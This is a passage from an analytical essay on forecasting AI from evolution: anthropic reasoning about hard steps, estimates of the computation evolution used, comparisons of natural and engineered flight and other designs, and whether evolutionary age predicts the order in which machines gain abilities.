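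Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some chosen group of observers, here everyone God created. After heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% are. If you find yourself in one of those rooms, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for a world with many observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you check your room. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms then cancels that advantage exactly, and the odds are even.

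Under the self-indication assumption, we should be practically certain that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, because there are vastly more people in our position if it evolves easily. The age of the Earth and the absence of visible aliens count somewhat against its being very easy, but they don't make the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis plausible. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable, because it settles an empirical question almost without evidence. Anyone who accepts the assumption and gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also be certain that it exists, which is a strong reason to hesitate before basing a forecast about AI on the assumption.

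If we reason as though we were a random sample from all evolved civilisations (the self-sampling assumption), the existence of human intelligence is no evidence of how hard it was to evolve, because every such civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet. The evidence has to come from parts of the evolutionary record that could have been different and still led to intelligence.

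### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution is useful evidence of how hard an ability is to evolve. Humans can only ask this question because their ancestors evolved intelligence, however unlikely that was. This selection effect doesn't apply to other lineages, so an ability that appeared a second time, outside the human line, is unlikely to have needed extraordinary luck.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Since then, octopuses have evolved large brains, good memories, visual signals and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, once simple nervous systems existed, brains capable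 of learning, memory and tool use were probably not exceedingly hard to evolve.

Shulman and Bostrom are careful about how far this argument goes. An octopus might owe its abilities to a kind of brain that can't develop into a human one, just as improving a chess program's chess can't turn it into a general intelligence. The luck may also have come earlier, in something that all these animals inherited. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. The evolution of nervous systems might have taken similar luck, since on Shulman and Bostrom's account it happened only once.

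No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This may be because people filled the niche for technological animals and wiped out their closest rivals, rather than because the last stretch of evolution was hard. Biologists still argue about whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may even have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives.

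Octopuses and crows are therefore informative about the older abilities, such as learning and solving physical puzzles, but much less so about language and mathematics, which no other animal has in anything like the human form.

### The cost of running evolution again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs an estimate of how much computation natural selection used. Shulman and Bostrom based theirs on neurons, because testing how well a simulated animal copes requires running its brain. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with about 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴. Allowing ten times as many for the whole animal kingdom gives 10²⁵. The human population before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total, too few to affect the estimate.

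A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP for each second it simulates. A model with realistic electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million, and a more detailed one needs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as that. More abstract models, which treat groups of neurons together, might need only a hundredth or a thousandth as many as the simple one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer must run the simulation a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate from these figures that the computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

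Their inputs support the upper figure but not the lower one:

- most detailed: 10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second
- least detailed: 10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP per second

The lower end should be 10³⁴ FLOP per second, a thousand times higher than they say. They may have divided by a thousand twice for the abstract models, which would give their 10³¹. The correction strengthens their argument that even a century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply power by about 10¹⁵, which would just about reach 10³¹ but fall far short of 10³⁴. Reaching 10³⁴ FLOP per second with today's hardware would take roughly ten billion billion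 H100 chips.

Nobody would need to copy evolution so faithfully, because natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of it acts on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. A clever animal may leave fewer offspring because its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature, or because its environment is so dangerous that it dies before it can benefit from what it learns. Programmers could select for intelligence directly and set tests that get gradually harder.

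Shulman and Bostrom say that these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cutting the corrected lower figure by five orders of magnitude would leave 10²⁹ FLOP per second, which is still far out of reach. Cutting it by 25 would leave 10⁹, less than an ordinary phone can do. A range that wide can't support a forecast, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be large enough for the argument to succeed.

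The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, as one of several "biological anchors" for how much computation it might take to train an AI that would transform the economy. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, quotes her calculation. She took nematode worms as the typical animal and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 FLOP per second:

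- 10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second
- 10²⁵ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed. A computer running at their corrected minimum for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the two estimates agree to within a factor of about three. Before the correction, they differed by a factor of about 300. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both estimates depend on a neuron model that takes little compute to run.

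Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate includes the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A simulated animal needs things to see, eat and run away from, which already existed for real animals. Simulating a world like the game Minecraft would take very little computation compared with the neurons, but a realistic planet might take far more than all of them. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the problem and thought that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. There is little evidence for either position, since nobody knows how rich a world has to be before intelligence evolves in it.

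In a draft titled *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's total against the energy Earth has received from the Sun. If living things had turned all of that energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain does, they could have performed at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. At the efficiency of the whole human body, the limit is 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra's figure exceeds both limits, but by a factor of five at most, which hardly matters on this scale.

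Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, and her overall forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2026, many forecasters thought that was too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error to her assumption about how fast algorithms would improve, rather than to biology. She expected effective computing power, which combines spending, chips and algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Growing from that to 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 32 years at the slower rate but fewer than 18 at the faster one. So even a forecaster who was sure that AI needed as much computation as evolution could have been wrong by 14 years about when it would arrive.

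Evolution's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP was far more than engineers needed for at least one kind of reasoning. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, and all the AI chips ever made could not have supplied that much computation by then.

### Why hard steps all seem to take equally long

The dates in the fossil record give us another way to get around the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared fairly late in the period when Earth can support life. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and by recent estimates the Sun will make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If evolving intelligence typically took much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.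 He concluded that it probably takes much longer, and that intelligence rarely evolves before a planet becomes uninhabitable.

Carter suggested that human evolution required one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. A hard step is an evolutionary change so unlikely that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet has available. We can learn almost nothing about how hard such steps were from when they happened.

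Suppose intelligence needs two hard steps, one after the other. The first takes 100 billion years on average and the second 10,000 billion, but a planet has 4 billion years for both. About one planet in 125,000 will succeed. How long does each step take on the planets that do?

A hard step is about equally likely to happen in any given million years, because 4 billion years is such a small part of the expected wait. If both steps did happen in time, their dates are therefore like two dates picked at random from the 4 billion years. On average, two random dates divide a period into three equal parts:

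- 4 billion years ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 billion years before the first step
- about 1.3 billion years between the first step and the second
- about 1.3 billion years left over at the end

One step is a hundred times as hard as the other, but their average durations differ by only about 1%. Chance shifts the dates on any single planet by far more than that, so someone with only the successful planet's record couldn't tell which step was harder.

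The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks. In his example, people each have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. Their times are a good guide to how hard the easy locks are. But the three hardest locks, which would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours, all seem to take about the same time, and so would a lock that normally takes a million years. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) uses this to argue that the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily.

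The habitable time left after people appeared does give a clue to the number of hard steps. If there were many, the last should fall close to the end of the planet's habitable period. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, then four-fifths of the time had passed when people appeared. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% of the planets that completed them all in time would have finished that early, and with hundreds the share would be so small that we can practically rule them out.

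This limits how much recent evolution could have depended on luck, which matters to AI forecasters. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman adds that engineers can ignore many earlier hard steps, since they already have computers and don't need to reinvent multicellular life. But early luck could still matter if the first nervous systems happened to be of a rare kind that works well at large sizes. Every later animal would have inherited the advantage, and we couldn't detect it from the dates or the octopus. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom think the self-sampling assumption gives the evolutionary argument moderate support at best.

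The calculation also assumes that each step is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended the model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. Where such disasters happen, the runs that succeed are those that get through the vulnerable steps quickly, so the gaps between steps partly reflect how often disasters strike.

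### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. People consider these improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more often, in lineages that died out without leaving a trace. For example, biologists long believed that a complex cell had only once turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into part of itself, more than a billion years ago. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, while more than 500,000 species of land plants descend from the older event.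 If those three species had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

The first lineage to take a step may also have stopped others from following. It could have taken all the food and space, or changed the conditions that made the step possible. For example, life probably needed air without oxygen to begin, and living things later added oxygen to the air.

A lack of oxygen is a good reason why the arrival of people should have been greatly delayed, though Carter had said it was hard to think of one. According to Mills and colleagues, people need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, which has been reliably available for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need much less, but the atmosphere probably had too little even for them during the first half of that history. Each step might have been likely once conditions allowed it. Mills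 and colleagues claim only to have found a testable alternative to the hard-step model, not to have refuted it.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025. He accepts that any one step might have happened only once conditions were right. But he asks why the steps are spaced fairly evenly, and why the typical gap, a little under a billion years, is close to the time Earth has left. The hard-step model predicts both, whereas without hard steps the match between the typical gap and the remaining time looks like a remarkable coincidence.

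The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, and the gaps on any single planet should vary a lot. The five candidates have four gaps between them, and the longest is two to three times the shortest. If the dates were random, as the model implies, the longest of four gaps would be more than three times the shortest about 90% of the time, so Earth's history is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts. The dates are also uncertain, and researchers chose the candidates partly because they looked important, so the pattern doesn't give either side much support.

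The dispute is still open. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines the genetic code and symbolic language as possible bottlenecks, a pair much like the one Carter proposed in 1983. The explanations from Hanson and from Mills and colleagues both undermine the age rule's use of time as a measure of difficulty. If Hanson is right, the gaps before hard steps are about the same length whether a step was merely unlikely or almost impossible. If Mills and colleagues are right, the long gaps mostly reflect how slowly the planet changed, and the next step may have evolved fairly quickly once conditions allowed it.

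## How do evolved and engineered solutions to the same problem compare?

The difficulty of evolutionary steps is hard to judge from their dates, so a forecaster could compare the results instead. Many problems have both evolved and engineered solutions. If machines usually perform about as well as their natural counterparts, or trail them by about the same factor each time, that relationship might hold for artificial brains too.

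In *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, listed 32 candidate problems to compare, including jumping, pumping blood and producing light. For each one, the group planned to find out how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and how similar their first equally good machine was to it. The page still describes the project as having no results, and flight is the only comparison in the project's wiki folder.

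### Two animals and ten machines

AI Impacts (2020) compared the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross with ten flying machines on two measures. One is how far a flyer gets on a kilojoule, which is about the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. The other multiplies the distance by the flyer's mass, so it gives credit for moving more weight. These are the group's middle estimates for seven of the twelve:

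| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model plane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The distance a flyer covers per unit of energy depends mostly on its size. A monarch butterfly weighs about 0.6 grams and a loaded jumbo jet weighs hundreds of tonnes, so the monarch gets further on the same amount of energy. When efficiency is measured as mass times distance per unit of energy, the jet is about three times as efficient as the butterfly. This second measure is a better guide to the quality of a design because it accounts for the difference in mass.

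AI Impacts concludes that engineers beat evolution on that measure, but the result depends on one aircraft. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) originally included only nine machines and put the albatross two to eight times ahead of the best of them, the jumbo jet. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won". In October 2022 the group added the Zephyr, an uncrewed plane with a 25-metre wingspan and a mass of 75 kilograms, which scores about fifty times as much as the albatross. The addition also cut the monarch's lead on distance from at least 3,000 times to about 200 times.

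### Where the Zephyr gets its energy

The Zephyr's score is wrong. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) took the length of a record flight that year and divided it by the energy in one full battery:

- 24 kg of batteries × 435 watt-hours per kg ≈ 37,600 kJ
- 56,000 km ÷ 37,600 kJ ≈ 1,490 m/kJ
- 1,490 m/kJ × 75 kg ≈ 111.7 kg·m/J

But the plane's batteries recharge from the sun every day and power it at night, according to *Solar-Powered Flight and Payload* by AALTO, its maker, so it didn't fly 56,000 kilometres on one charge. AI Impacts gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which was the previous record, while the U.S. Army's *APNT/Space CFT concludes high altitude experimentation* (2022) puts it at 64 days. The Zephyr therefore recharged its batteries on about 60 days, and the score leaves out both that energy and the solar power that ran the motors by day.

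AI Impacts left out the solar energy the Zephyr collects because it didn't count energy that flyers gather from their surroundings, including the wind the albatross uses. Leaving out the wind favours the albatross a great deal, since soaring gives it about ten times the propulsive force of flapping, according to National Geographic's *How giant birds can fly nearly 10,000 miles in one go*. But sunlight is the Zephyr's fuel, as fish and squid are the albatross's. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) counts all the energy the bird's body uses in flight, even though it can refuel along the way. The closest equivalent for the Zephyr is all the electricity it uses. Counting only one battery charge would make the same plane seem more efficient with every day it stays up.

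Basic physics also rules the score out. A plane in level flight has to overcome drag, which equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. This ratio is also the number of metres the plane can glide forward for each metre of height it loses. With g for the strength of gravity (9.8 m/s²), the measure works out as:

- mass × distance ÷ energy = lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency of propulsion ÷ g

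A plane with a perfect motor and propeller would need a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100 to score 111.7. With that ratio, it could glide more than a kilometre for every metre it sank. The best gliders travel about 70 metres for every metre they sink.

Arum, Grace and colleagues (2020), in *Energy Management of Solar-Powered Aircraft-Based High Altitude Platform for Wireless Communications*, provide what is needed for a better figure. They estimated that a plane of the Zephyr's size and weight needs 243 watts to fly level at 20 metres per second, which is about what a fit cyclist can keep up for an hour. The record flight averaged only about 10 metres per second over the ground. The two speeds give:

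- 20 m/s ÷ 243 W × 75 kg ≈ 6.2 kg·m/J
- 10 m/s ÷ 243 W × 75 kg ≈ 3.1 kg·m/J

The albatross's range is 1.4 to 3.0, so the Zephyr is slightly ahead. The plane's score is probably too high, because the 243 watts assume a lift-to-drag ratio of 77, which would beat the best gliders, and leave out the onboard electronics. Counting the sunlight that hits the Zephyr's cells, instead of the electricity they produce, would lower its score by a further factor of about 2.7, at the 37.5% cell efficiency that Arum and colleagues assume. The bird and the plane are close enough that a reasonable change in the accounting determines which scores higher.

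The correction lowers the Zephyr's score to between 40 and 80 m/kJ. The monarch then travels several thousand times as far per unit of energy as the Zephyr, not 200 times, and both animals are again ahead of every machine, as they were in 2020. The monarch's score is rough. The highest estimate in AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* assumes that a monarch in flight uses barely more energy than a resting butterfly. To do so, it would have to soar nearly all the way, because flapping takes 24 to 31 times as much energy as gliding, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*.

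AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample would be weak evidence even if the figures were perfect. The group chose its cases informally. It started with the jumbo jet and the two animals, found that their scores were surprisingly similar once mass was taken into account, and then looked for unusually efficient machines. It also included several other planes "for reasons that are now obscure". It did not search for unusually efficient animals, so the comparison is between the best of ten machines and the best of two animals. Neither evolution nor engineering optimizes for these measures, since an airliner has to carry passengers on a schedule and an albatross has to find a mate and raise a chick.

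### Good enough to fly

In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that an albatross is the best that evolution could produce for low-energy, long-distance flight. They used the wing outlines of 1,139 birds to generate a grid of 506 possible outlines, including many that no living bird has, and discarded 75 whose lines crossed. They scored the rest on four properties, including agility and slenderness, which reduces the energy needed for travel. They then looked at where real birds fell on the grid.

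The wings of birds that hunt insects in the air averaged more than 90% similarity to the ideal outline for their style of flight. Hummingbirds also did well, as did penguins, which use their wings to swim. Ocean-soaring birds such as albatrosses have the most slender wings, but they averaged only 65% similarity to the ideal for low-energy travel. Many species, mostly perching birds, weren't close to the best on any of the measures. In University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*, the lead researcher says that a good enough wing shape is sufficient for most of the birds people see every day.

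An albatross has to land to nest, and longer, thinner wings would make landing and taking off harder. An engineer designing an aircraft for a long runway can ignore that problem.

*The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* (2016) has clear limits. Walters and colleagues used flat outlines of fully spread wings and ignored the bird's size and the way the wing moves. Their method underestimates how much the gaps between condors' wingtip feathers reduce drag. A wing also counts as "optimal" only for the property that the researchers matched to each style of flight, and selection may have been acting on something else. The best wing for a plane would not necessarily suit a bird either, since air flows differently around something small and slow, which the paper lists among the important differences between birds and planes.

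Still, the result counts against the second step of the age rule, that a long time under selection produces a lot of accumulated design. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years, and the lead researcher sees no reason to expect a general trend towards better wing shapes from now on. If most wings became good enough long ago, their shape improved little for flight during much of that time, and an engineer has less to match than the trait's age suggests.

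### Kidneys, leaves and chips

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report drew on a broader comparison of natural and human designs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander names its author as Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano estimated that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts to do the same job. Manufacturing adds a further factor of 100 to 10,000. The gap surprised him by being so small and so consistent. His estimates, which he rounded to powers of ten, include:

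| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | Machine's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Plant | Time to repay its own cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | Computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
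| Digital camera | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

Solar panels appear in two comparisons, with opposite results. In one, a commercial panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store only 1 or 2% as plant matter. Sugar is easier to store than electricity, but the panel stays ahead even after its electricity is converted to fuel, which Christiano thought possible at about 40% efficiency.

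Plants recover what went into building them much faster than solar panels do, because plants build themselves. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so they recover it in that time. Christiano put the cost of a panel at $1 per watt of capacity. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the panel has to run at full power for 20,000 hours to repay that, or 4,000 days with five hours of strong sun a day. He converted the whole price into energy, although energy is usually a minority of a manufacturer's costs, and he conceded that this could exaggerate nature's lead by up to a factor of ten. Even with that correction, the plant would be hundreds of times faster. Whether engineers have matched photosynthesis depends on whether they need a panel that can make more panels.

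The kidney figure is probably much too high. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts averaged over the week. Christiano didn't know how much power kidneys use, so he guessed half a watt from their share of body weight. But kidneys use more energy for their weight than most organs do. They account for roughly 8% of the energy a resting body uses, or about 6 watts. The machine therefore uses less than thirty times as much power as the kidneys, rather than several hundred times as much.

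How muscles and motors compare depends on whether one looks at parts or whole limbs. *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles* reports that biological motors, from single molecules to whole muscles, exert similar force per unit of cross-sectional area, and that engineered motors come very close to them. But Christiano's notes describe an industrial robot arm that weighs 20 kilograms without its power source and lifts only 5. He says a 4-kilogram human arm can lift 20, so by his figures the human arm lifts twenty times as much for its weight. Burden's team found the same pattern in running robots, whose parts compare better with their biological counterparts than the whole robots do with animals.

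Cotra wanted to know how much more computation an artificial brain would need than a natural one. She combined Christiano's table with a comparison between AI systems and animals with apparently similar computing power. For example, a program that played the video game StarCraft had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive, though Alexander asked, "Impressive at what?" Cotra settled on ten times as much computation as a natural brain, which put a human-level AI at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

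A penalty like this makes sense only if the gap between nature and engineering is similar across fields, and Christiano's own figures for computing give reason to doubt this. He estimated that a brain performs up to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts. A desktop processor from 2000 performed 5 × 10⁸ on the same power, so the brain was two million times as efficient. It was only 300 times as efficient as the V100, a chip from 2017. (He lowered this to between 10 and 100, partly because the chip calculates more precisely than a brain seems to need.) The H100 of 2022 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 700 watts, which makes the brain 35 times as efficient. By his account, digital cameras narrowed their gap with the eye only slightly between 2003 and 2008. Gaps that change at such different rates can be similar in one decade and very different in the next.

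### Engines as strong as a bird

Early planes were useful even though they were very inefficient. The Wright Flyer flew with an efficiency score about a fiftieth of the albatross's. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this kind of contrast to challenge the common argument that powerful AI is far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood.

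He imagines a debate between Shorty, who expects such AI soon, and Longs, who expects a long wait, then has them debate flying machines in the late 1800s in the same way. Longs points out that birds flap, that nobody knows how they soar or keep their balance, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Shorty replies that the key variable is how much power an engine delivers for its weight, and that once engines surpass bird muscle on this measure, people will work out the details within a few years.

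Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on the power and weight of historical engines. Their power-to-weight ratio improved over time and matched that of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew, as Kokotajlo had guessed before he saw any data. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that engine power determined the decade in which it was invented. With an engine a hundred times as powerful for its weight, he argues, even a crude craft with a few rotors would fly. He says that Leonardo da Vinci's machine would have failed even with a more powerful engine, but more power increases the number of designs that work, so inventors need less insight to find one.

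For AI, Shorty's key variables are network size and training time. The equivalent of bird muscle is a network as big as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime.

Kokotajlo's main argument, which doesn't depend on the engine data, is that the human brain would be complicated whether or not a simple network was enough for AI that transforms the world. Suppose a fairly simple network with ten times the size and training of a human brain would be enough. The human brain would still look just as it does. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth even more dangerous, and a childhood ten times as long would give a child far more chances to die. Selection would therefore favour specialised circuits and instincts that get more out of a small brain. Some of the brain's complexity may only keep people interested in things like food and sex, without making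 them more capable. Kokotajlo therefore counts the brain's complexity as "almost zero evidence" that such AI is far away.

This argument is convincing within limits, but the brain's complexity does suggest that a simple design of the same size would perform worse, because otherwise selection would have been unlikely to keep the complicated one. An engineer who wants a simple design must make up the difference with size and training. Kokotajlo supposes that ten times as much is enough. But the brain would look the same if the true factor were ten million, and the machine would then be a very long way off.

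### Two tests for an objection

Kokotajlo accepts some arguments based on what brains can do and machines can't. He argues that such an argument is valid only if it shows that the AI in question needs the missing property, and that engineers won't find it soon after their systems have enough size and training. Planes didn't need a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to take off from rough ground, and although they needed a way to stay stable and steer, inventors found one quickly.

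He illustrates this with data efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example. People need far fewer examples than AI systems do, but that alone is not an objection. A critic could meet the test of necessity by arguing that transformative AI has to do tasks such as running companies, leading armies and designing chips. A slow learner would make too many damaging mistakes at these, and the world would have changed by the time it had enough experience. The critic could meet the other test by saying that researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn from less data. Larger networks do learn from less, but if the trend continued, networks hundreds of times larger would still fall short of people. A computer search for a better method might take nearly as long as evolution's did.

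Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He hadn't checked its claims, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was far off because machines lacked a bird's efficiency or control in the air.

Events since then suggest that the answer varies between tasks. Language models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet one of them, Claude, did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Understanding AI reported in November 2026, so that work didn't require human-like data efficiency. Such efficiency may matter more for driving, as LeCun's complaint about self-driving cars suggests.

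### One case, chosen in hindsight

Flight is a single example whose outcome was already known, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. He asked for a more thorough study of machines with obvious biological counterparts, and thought that if flight turned out to be typical, it would be strong evidence for AI arriving soon. The AI Impacts project could have supplied such a study, but it covered only flight and compared efficiency rather than dates.

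Power for weight is also an easy variable to choose in hindsight. Someone in 1890 could just as well have tracked the strength of building materials or the understanding of lift. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* emphasises that, besides building an engine, the Wrights studied birds, tested models of lift in wind tunnels and built new kinds of glider. Samuel Langley's engine produced about 52 horsepower, compared with 12 for the Wrights' engine, which weighed nearly as much, but his machine still fell into the Potomac in the autumn of 1903. This fits Kokotajlo's view that insight determined who succeeded, but it also shows that the remaining problems were still substantial once there was enough power.

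The pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross is a harder case for Kokotajlo. He estimates that human muscle delivers only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, yet in 1979, 76 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, a cyclist flew this plane across the English Channel. So flight never physically required matching a bird's muscles. Early inventors needed roughly bird-level power for weight because their wings and materials were poor. To predict flight from this milestone, a forecaster would have to know how good the rest of the design would be.

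The engine data also have gaps. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines, most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo is probably right that these problems don't change the overall picture, since he claims only that flight arrived at about the right time.

Running doesn't follow the same pattern, because motors as good as muscle didn't quickly lead to robots that could run like animals. For AI, the closest we have to a result so far comes from combining Kokotajlo's milestone with Erdil's estimate that the leading systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a human brain. Two years later AI was proving famous theorems, but no robot could do a plumber's job. Shorty and Longs could therefore each still find support for their view. The evidence for flight was clearer, since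 after December 1903 nobody could reasonably deny that a machine had flown.

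## Has evolutionary age predicted the order of AI progress?

By late 2026, machines had acquired enough abilities to allow a comparison between the order in which they acquired them and the order the age rule predicts. The table below lists seven abilities from most recently evolved to oldest. The seven are not a random sample, and several entries are debatable, so the comparison illustrates the rule but does not test it.

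| Ability | Rough age | When machines reached a human level |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Under 100 years | 2025–26, for many tasks |
| Chess | 1,500 years | 1997 |
| Research mathematics | 2,500 years | 2026 |
| Written arithmetic | 4,000 years | 1642 |
| Fluent language | 100,000 years or more | About 2023 |
| Handling household objects | 60 million years | Not yet |
| Recognising objects by sight | 500 million years | 2010s |

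The first four ages belong to activities that people invented, and the age of language is one estimate in a long dispute. The last two belong to parts of the body: the gripping hands of early primates and eyes that form an image. Mixing these two kinds of dates makes the rule look better. If chess is dated by the age of the game, folding towels could be dated by the age of cloth, and housework would then be a recent skill that machines still haven't mastered.

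The dates for machines are just as uncertain. The table dates arithmetic from Pascal's adding machine, but Erdil counts from the computers of the 1950s. Chess could be dated to 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, or to 1997, when it won a match. No single event marks when machines became fluent in language, and 2023 is a guess based on the spread of ChatGPT. "Human level" also means different things in different rows, since the dates for chess and research mathematics compare machines with the best people and the others with ordinary people.

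The rule predicts that machines will reach the younger of any two abilities first. This is true of 11 of the 21 pairs in the table. Exactly half of all possible orders would do at least as well, so age predicted the order of these abilities no better than chance. If arithmetic is dated to the animal number sense, which is hundreds of millions of years old, the rule holds for 9 pairs.

Moravec only contrasted old perception and movement with recent abstract thought, and didn't rank the abilities within either group. If language counts as recent, as Erdil counts it, the table has five recent abilities and two old ones, which make ten pairs of one recent and one old ability. In seven pairs, the recent ability came first, as Moravec would expect. Five of those seven involve household handling, which comes last. Sight, the other old ability, came after two of the recent ones and before three.

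The age rule predicted progress in conversation better than the popular version of Moravec's paradox did. In 2021, Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, along with seeing and walking down a crowded pavement, because people do all three without much thought. Conversation evolved more recently than the other two, so the age rule predicts that it should be easier to build. Fluent chatbots arrived within about two years of Mitchell's paper. Erdil found it unsurprising that engineers built them before autonomous robots.

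### Vision came too early

Animals have depended on sight for about 500 million years, and selection pressure on it was high for most of that time, so by the age rule it should have been one of the last abilities AI acquired. But programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects in photographs around 2012 and 2013, as Narayanan recounts in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. The cause was deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of simple units on large numbers of examples. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*, but they lacked fast enough hardware, which graphics chips later supplied. Mitchell adds that they also lacked the huge sets of pictures that researchers later collected from the web. Moravec had said that ordinary computers were far too weak for perception, so he was right about one obstacle. Engineers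 overcame it without rediscovering most of what selection had built into the eye and brain.

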